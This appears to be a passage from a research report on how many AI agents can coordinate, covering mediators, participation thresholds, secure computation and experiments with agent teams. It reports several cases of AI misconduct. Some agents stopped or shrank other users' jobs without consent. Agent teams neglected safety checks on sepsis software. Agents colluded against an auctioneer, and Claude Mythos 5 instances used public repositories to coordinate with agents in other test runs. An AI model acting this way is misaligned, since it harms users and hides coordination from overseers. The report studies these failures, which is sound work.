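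A mediator can also get agents to act differently from one another by advising each one privately. In *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game*, Mitsche, Saad and Saia (2013) calculate how much this helps a very large crowd deciding whether to go to a bar. Suppose each person who stays home gets a penalty of 1. The penalty for going is 2.1 if nobody else goes, 0 if 90% go, and 1 if everyone goes, and it changes linearly in between. The paper's formulas give an average penalty of 1 in the best Nash equilibrium and about 0.18 with the best mediator.

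That mediator usually sends a random 90% of people to the bar, but one time in twelve it tells everybody to stay home. If it never did this, a person advised to stay home would know the bar was pleasant and would go anyway. The risk of finding the bar empty makes staying home just as good as going.

### Getting enough agents to join

Groups may also depend on a minimum number of members. In an example calculated for this report, each of 100 agents can pay 1 to give every agent, including itself, 0.05. An agent gets only 0.05 back from its own payment, so no agent pays. If all agents paid, each would gain a net $100 \cdot 0.05 - 1 = 4$.

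A mediator offers to pay on its members' behalf, but only if at least $m$ agents join. Suppose $m = 50$ and exactly 50 agents join. Each member gets $50 \cdot 0.05 - 1 = 1.5$, and each outsider gets 2.5.

- If a member leaves, the mediator stops paying and everyone gets 0, so no member wants to leave.
- If an outsider joins, it gets $51 \cdot 0.05 - 1 = 1.55$ instead of 2.5, so no outsider wants to join.
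- If more than 50 have joined, each member would do better to leave.

In equilibrium, therefore, either exactly 50 agents join or so few join that one more would make no difference. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) shows more generally that if $m$ members are enough to make contributing worthwhile for them, either exactly $m$ players join or the arrangement never starts. In this example, contributing is worthwhile only if $m$ is above 20.

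The agents also have to settle which 50 will join. There are about $10^{29}$ possible groups, all of them equilibria, and every agent would prefer to stay out. The same difficulty arises when the agents are unequal. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021) shows that if the rewards are large enough, every group that reaches the threshold but would miss it if any one member left is a Nash equilibrium.

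With a threshold of 100, an agent gains nothing by staying out. Joining is safe because no agent contributes unless all do, and if all join, each gets 4. But the scheme doesn't run if even one agent is missing. If each agent fails independently 1% of the time, for example because its message doesn't arrive, the scheme runs with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

A slightly lower threshold works much better. With $m = 98$ and all 100 agents trying to join, the scheme runs 92% of the time. Each agent still has a reason to join:

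1. If the other 99 all try to join, exactly 97 of them succeed with probability 0.183. One more member then starts the scheme and gains $98 \cdot 0.05 - 1 = 3.9$.
2. At least 98 of them succeed with probability 0.739. The scheme then runs anyway, and joining costs 0.95.
3. The expected gain is $0.183 \cdot 3.9 \approx 0.71$ and the expected loss is $0.739 \cdot 0.95 \approx 0.70$, so joining just pays.

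With a threshold of 97, joining would no longer be worthwhile. The table shows the outcomes when each agent that tries to join has a 1% chance of failing.

| Threshold | Agents that try to join | Chance that the scheme runs | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 98 | 100 | 92% | 3.65 |
| 100 | 100 | 37% | 1.46 |

The threshold of 50 provides no safety margin, because only 50 agents try to join and one failure is enough to stop the scheme.

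Deposits help with agents that join and then fail to pay. If each member deposits 1 when it joins, the mediator can take the payment from the deposit even if the member has gone offline. Failures then matter only at sign-up, which the mediator can keep open until everyone has replied. If this cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, a scheme that needs all 100 agents runs about 90% of the time. But a deposit can't make an unwilling agent join, and when all 100 must join, one unwilling agent can block the scheme or demand payment to join.

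Refusals were common in an experiment with people. In *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025), groups of 4, 8 or 12 students could bind themselves to contribute to a common pot. Each student first said whether they were willing to take part, and the willing ones then had to approve the arrangement unanimously. Students who stayed out also benefited. The financial incentives were the same for all group sizes, but groups of four formed an arrangement 41% of the time, groups of eight 15%, and groups of twelve 11%.

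About a fifth of voters always rejected an arrangement that covered most of their group but not all of it. At least one such voter was present in 42% of groups of four and 90% of groups of twelve. In larger groups, people who had stayed out were also less likely to change their minds after a failed vote.

A lower threshold doesn't necessarily help. Gerber and colleagues found that groups of four formed no more arrangements when three members were enough than when all four had to join. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) reports that people cooperated less in larger groups, even with the main incentives held constant. AI agents may not share people's dislike of free-riders, but with 100 owners writing the instructions, at least one agent may have another reason to refuse.

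### Agents that can't communicate

Some tasks don't require a common decision. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) gives an exact criterion for when the parts of a computer system have to coordinate. Roughly, they don't have to if new information can add to earlier results but never contradict them. A growing list of road-closure reports meets this condition. If two groups of agents lose contact, each can keep collecting reports, and they can merge their lists later.

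Awarding the nine o'clock slot doesn't meet the condition, because giving it to A rules out giving it to B. If the two groups lose contact while both answers are still possible, they must either wait or risk giving different answers. They can avoid this by choosing a procedure in advance, such as "if we lose contact, the slot goes to whichever company didn't have it yesterday", which works as long as both groups know who had it.

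Agents that have never been in contact can't agree on a procedure in advance, so each has to find one that the others will find too. It helps if one procedure stands out, but less so in large groups. If each agent independently picks the most obvious procedure with probability 0.9, two agents both pick it 81% of the time, ten agents all pick it 35% of the time, and a hundred agents almost never all pick it. Large groups therefore need procedures that still work when some agents follow a different one.

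Defenders of deference suggest that an agent give many procedures some influence over its action instead of relying on just one, much as many circuits inside a language model contribute to the next word it produces.

Suppose there are three obvious ways to assign the slot: by arrival time, by how soon the load will spoil, and by turns. A favors arrival time and B favors taking turns. If each agent follows only its favorite, and the procedures' answers are independent coin flips, the agents agree half the time. Now suppose each agent gives all three procedures some weight, each less than one half, and follows the weighted majority. Any two procedures then outweigh the third, so both agents always pick the company that at least two procedures select, even though their weights differ.

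This works only if the agents consider the same procedures. If B replaces one of the three with one A hasn't considered, they agree 75% of the time. With no procedures in common, agreement falls back to 50%.

Critics object that nothing guarantees that agents' procedures will overlap. There are endless possible procedures, and a procedure for choosing among them would raise the same problem. One critic imagined a being in an unreachable part of the universe that will give \$1 million to charity if you burn \$1,000, and only \$1,000 if you don't. The critic asked how you could know that it would do this rather than laugh at you for wasting your money.

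A defender conceded that the idea of a shared procedure adds little to this example, which stipulates that you know what the being will do. Otherwise, the defender relied on the earlier argument that an agent needs to know only how common it is for agents to follow a procedure, not what a particular counterpart will do.

Agents that can't communicate have little evidence of how many others follow a jointly specified procedure, unless they know they are similar to each other. Two agents built on the same model may well find the same procedures obvious.

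### Replacing the mediator with messages

Agents that can exchange messages can sometimes run the procedure jointly, without an outsider, while keeping their inputs secret. Cryptographers call this *secure multiparty computation*. It suits agents that often work with new partners and have no time to find a mediator they all trust.

Suppose A and B hold the secret numbers 5 and 2. They want to work out the total with C and D without revealing either number to them:

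1. A picks a random line that has the value 5 at $x = 0$, such as $5 + 3x$. The four agents receive its values at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$, which are 8, 11, 14 and 17.
2. B does the same with $2 + 4x$. The values are 6, 10, 14 and 18.
3. Each agent adds its two values and publishes the sum. The sums are 14, 21, 28 and 35.
4. These lie on the line $7 + 7x$, which has the value 7 at $x = 0$. This is the total.

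Real protocols use a finite number system in which an agent can learn nothing about the secret from a single value. But two agents could find a line by combining their values, so protecting the secret from larger groups requires more complicated curves.

Multiplication requires more communication, because multiplying two lines gives a curve and the agents must exchange further messages to turn it back into a line. According to Kim, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Big Secrets Small Shares*, the data sent per multiplication originally grew with the square of the number of agents, but a 2007 method made the growth linear. Kim and colleagues reduce the data further by using smaller shares, though the secrets are then safe from fewer colluding agents.

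Participants may also depart from the protocol. Let $k$ be the number of agents that may depart together for their own gain, and $t$ the number that may do anything. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) gives the conditions under which $n$ agents can still replace a mediator. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) adds the case where messages may take unpredictably long to arrive. The last column applies both papers' conditions to 100 agents, of which up to 10 may do anything.

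| What the agents have | Condition | Largest possible $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels with unpredictable delays | $n > 4k + 4t$ | 14 |
| Private channels with reliable timing | $n > 3k + 3t$ | 23 |
| Reliable timing, known preferences and a way to punish deviation | $n > 2k + 3t$ | 34 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | $n > k + t$ | 89 |

In the last case, an agent may still gain a small amount by deviating. Two companies flipping a coin for a slot meet only the condition for this case, since $k = 1$, $t = 0$ and $n = 2$, so they need cryptography.

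The exchange also takes longer than asking a mediator. With reliable timing, the running time is at most proportional to $nNc$, where $N$ is the number of rounds of communication with the mediator and $c$ is the number of layers in its computation.

Self-interested agents also have a reason to cheat at the end, because an agent that has received everyone else's shares can work out the result without sending its own. Protocols often prevent this by adding fake rounds. An agent then can't tell which round contains the real result, so it risks getting caught if it holds back its share.

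Earlier schemes of this kind required each agent to send a number of messages proportional to $n$. *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (Dani, Movahedi and Saia, 2012) arranges the agents in a tree in which each communicates only with its neighbors, so the number of bits each sends grows only with the logarithm of $n$. But the method only recovers a secret that a dealer has already divided among the agents, which is much less than a mediator can do.

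Abraham, Dolev and Halpern acknowledge that replacing the mediator shifts trust to the private channels and sometimes to the directory of keys. Messages also can't replace a mediator's power to act. They are enough for a coin flip in the slot game, because both agents want to follow the result. But in the participation example, an agent could take part in the joint computation and then keep its money, so those agents need something that controls the payments, such as a smart contract.

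### One agent per user or one for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when several people's agents share a resource. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request, with teams of agents that each served one user and could message each other. The table shows results for three of their four environments. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third gives how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

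| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth environment, agents arranged group orders and bookings. The coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

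Many agents in larger teams did nothing. When 4 agents shared a computing budget, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once, but with 16 agents, only 10% and 25% did. The GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Adding a team leader helped at every team size. With leaders instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 outperformed the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not.

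In the merge queue, four agents competed to get their code accepted before a deadline. Telling all four the release manager's priority order and having a leader drop the last item raised the result to 97% for both models. Opus 5 did about as well without a leader once its agents knew the order, and so did Sonnet 5 if its agents were also told to drop the last item. At the clinic, agents were given standing instructions to book urgent patients that day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the rates with coordinators.

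Rules helped less when agents got the necessary information too late. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the relevant request, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. House rules against overriding others or checking out early helped somewhat. The researchers also reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. For Opus 5, this fixed 73% of cases, compared with 46% for unchanged reruns. Giving a leader sole control of checkout made almost no difference.

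These experiments show that messages alone often fail, and that a short shared rule can do much of what a coordinator would do. They don't compare deference with mutual simulation, since no team relied on detailed models of the other agents. The researchers also wrote the rules, so the agents didn't have to agree on them. A user whose code came last in the order might have wanted a different rule.

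### Publishing a rule and making someone responsible

Agents can neglect a published rule even when they share a goal. In November 2026, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of one manager and eight programmers that all ran the same Claude model. In one task, the teams wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to \$1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both.

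The teams put less weight on safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases their software caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. Agents in teams tested the complete system less often and were less likely to fix dangers they found outside their own part of the work. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help.

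The researchers then had the manager publish a safety specification, appoint one programmer to take charge of safety, or do both. Across the five models, they estimated the following gains over an ordinary team:

| Change | Additional share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Published specification | 15 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |

More testing, discovery and fixing explained 76% of the safety lead's effect but only 6% of the specification's. The specification seems to have made the programmers more cautious in their own parts without making anyone check the whole. Combining the two was also the most reliable change in a second task, recommending news articles, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

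This suggests that weakly linked agents need someone with the responsibility and authority to check the overall result, as well as a published procedure. They may find it harder to appoint anyone because they have no manager. The study used only Claude models, and its agents had no competing interests.

### When everyone relies on the same procedure

A shared procedure can cause many agents to fail at once. Suppose 100 agents each use their own procedure, and each procedure has an independent 1% chance of mishandling an unusual case. On average one agent fails, and it is extremely unlikely that all 100 do. If they all use the same procedure, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. Sharing a procedure is therefore worse if the errors compound, for example if every truck heads for the same gate. The agents can prepare for an outage by agreeing on a fallback,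 such as taking turns, but an error that nobody notices won't trigger the fallback.

A widely used procedure is also a more attractive target for bribery. In the slot game, the winner gets 2 more than the loser, so a bribe for one ruling is worth at most 2. Control of a procedure that assigns 10,000 such slots could be worth up to 20,000. Groups can save effort by letting a few members run the procedure, but Dani and colleagues warn that this makes bribery more likely. A briber needs 51 agents to control a majority vote of 100, but only 3 to control a committee of 5.

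Agents may keep following a procedure that harms them. Mitsche and colleagues cite a two-player game in which a badly designed mediator leads to twice the total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium, and they say this ratio has no upper limit in larger games. Each player follows the mediator's advice because ignoring it alone wouldn't leave that player better off. To do better, the players would have to abandon the advice together, which requires the coordination the mediator was supposed to provide.

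Agents can also coordinate at other people's expense. Suppose the warehouse auctions the nine o'clock slot, which is worth 2 more to each company than a later one. If A and B compete, they may bid the price up to almost 2. If they first flip a coin and only the winner bids, the warehouse gets almost nothing. AI agents have already coordinated in ways their developers didn't intend. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes instances of Claude Mythos 5 that used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

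The warehouse has a better chance of noticing such an arrangement if the companies use a public procedure. If they compute the result jointly and in secret, the warehouse sees only that one of them didn't bid.
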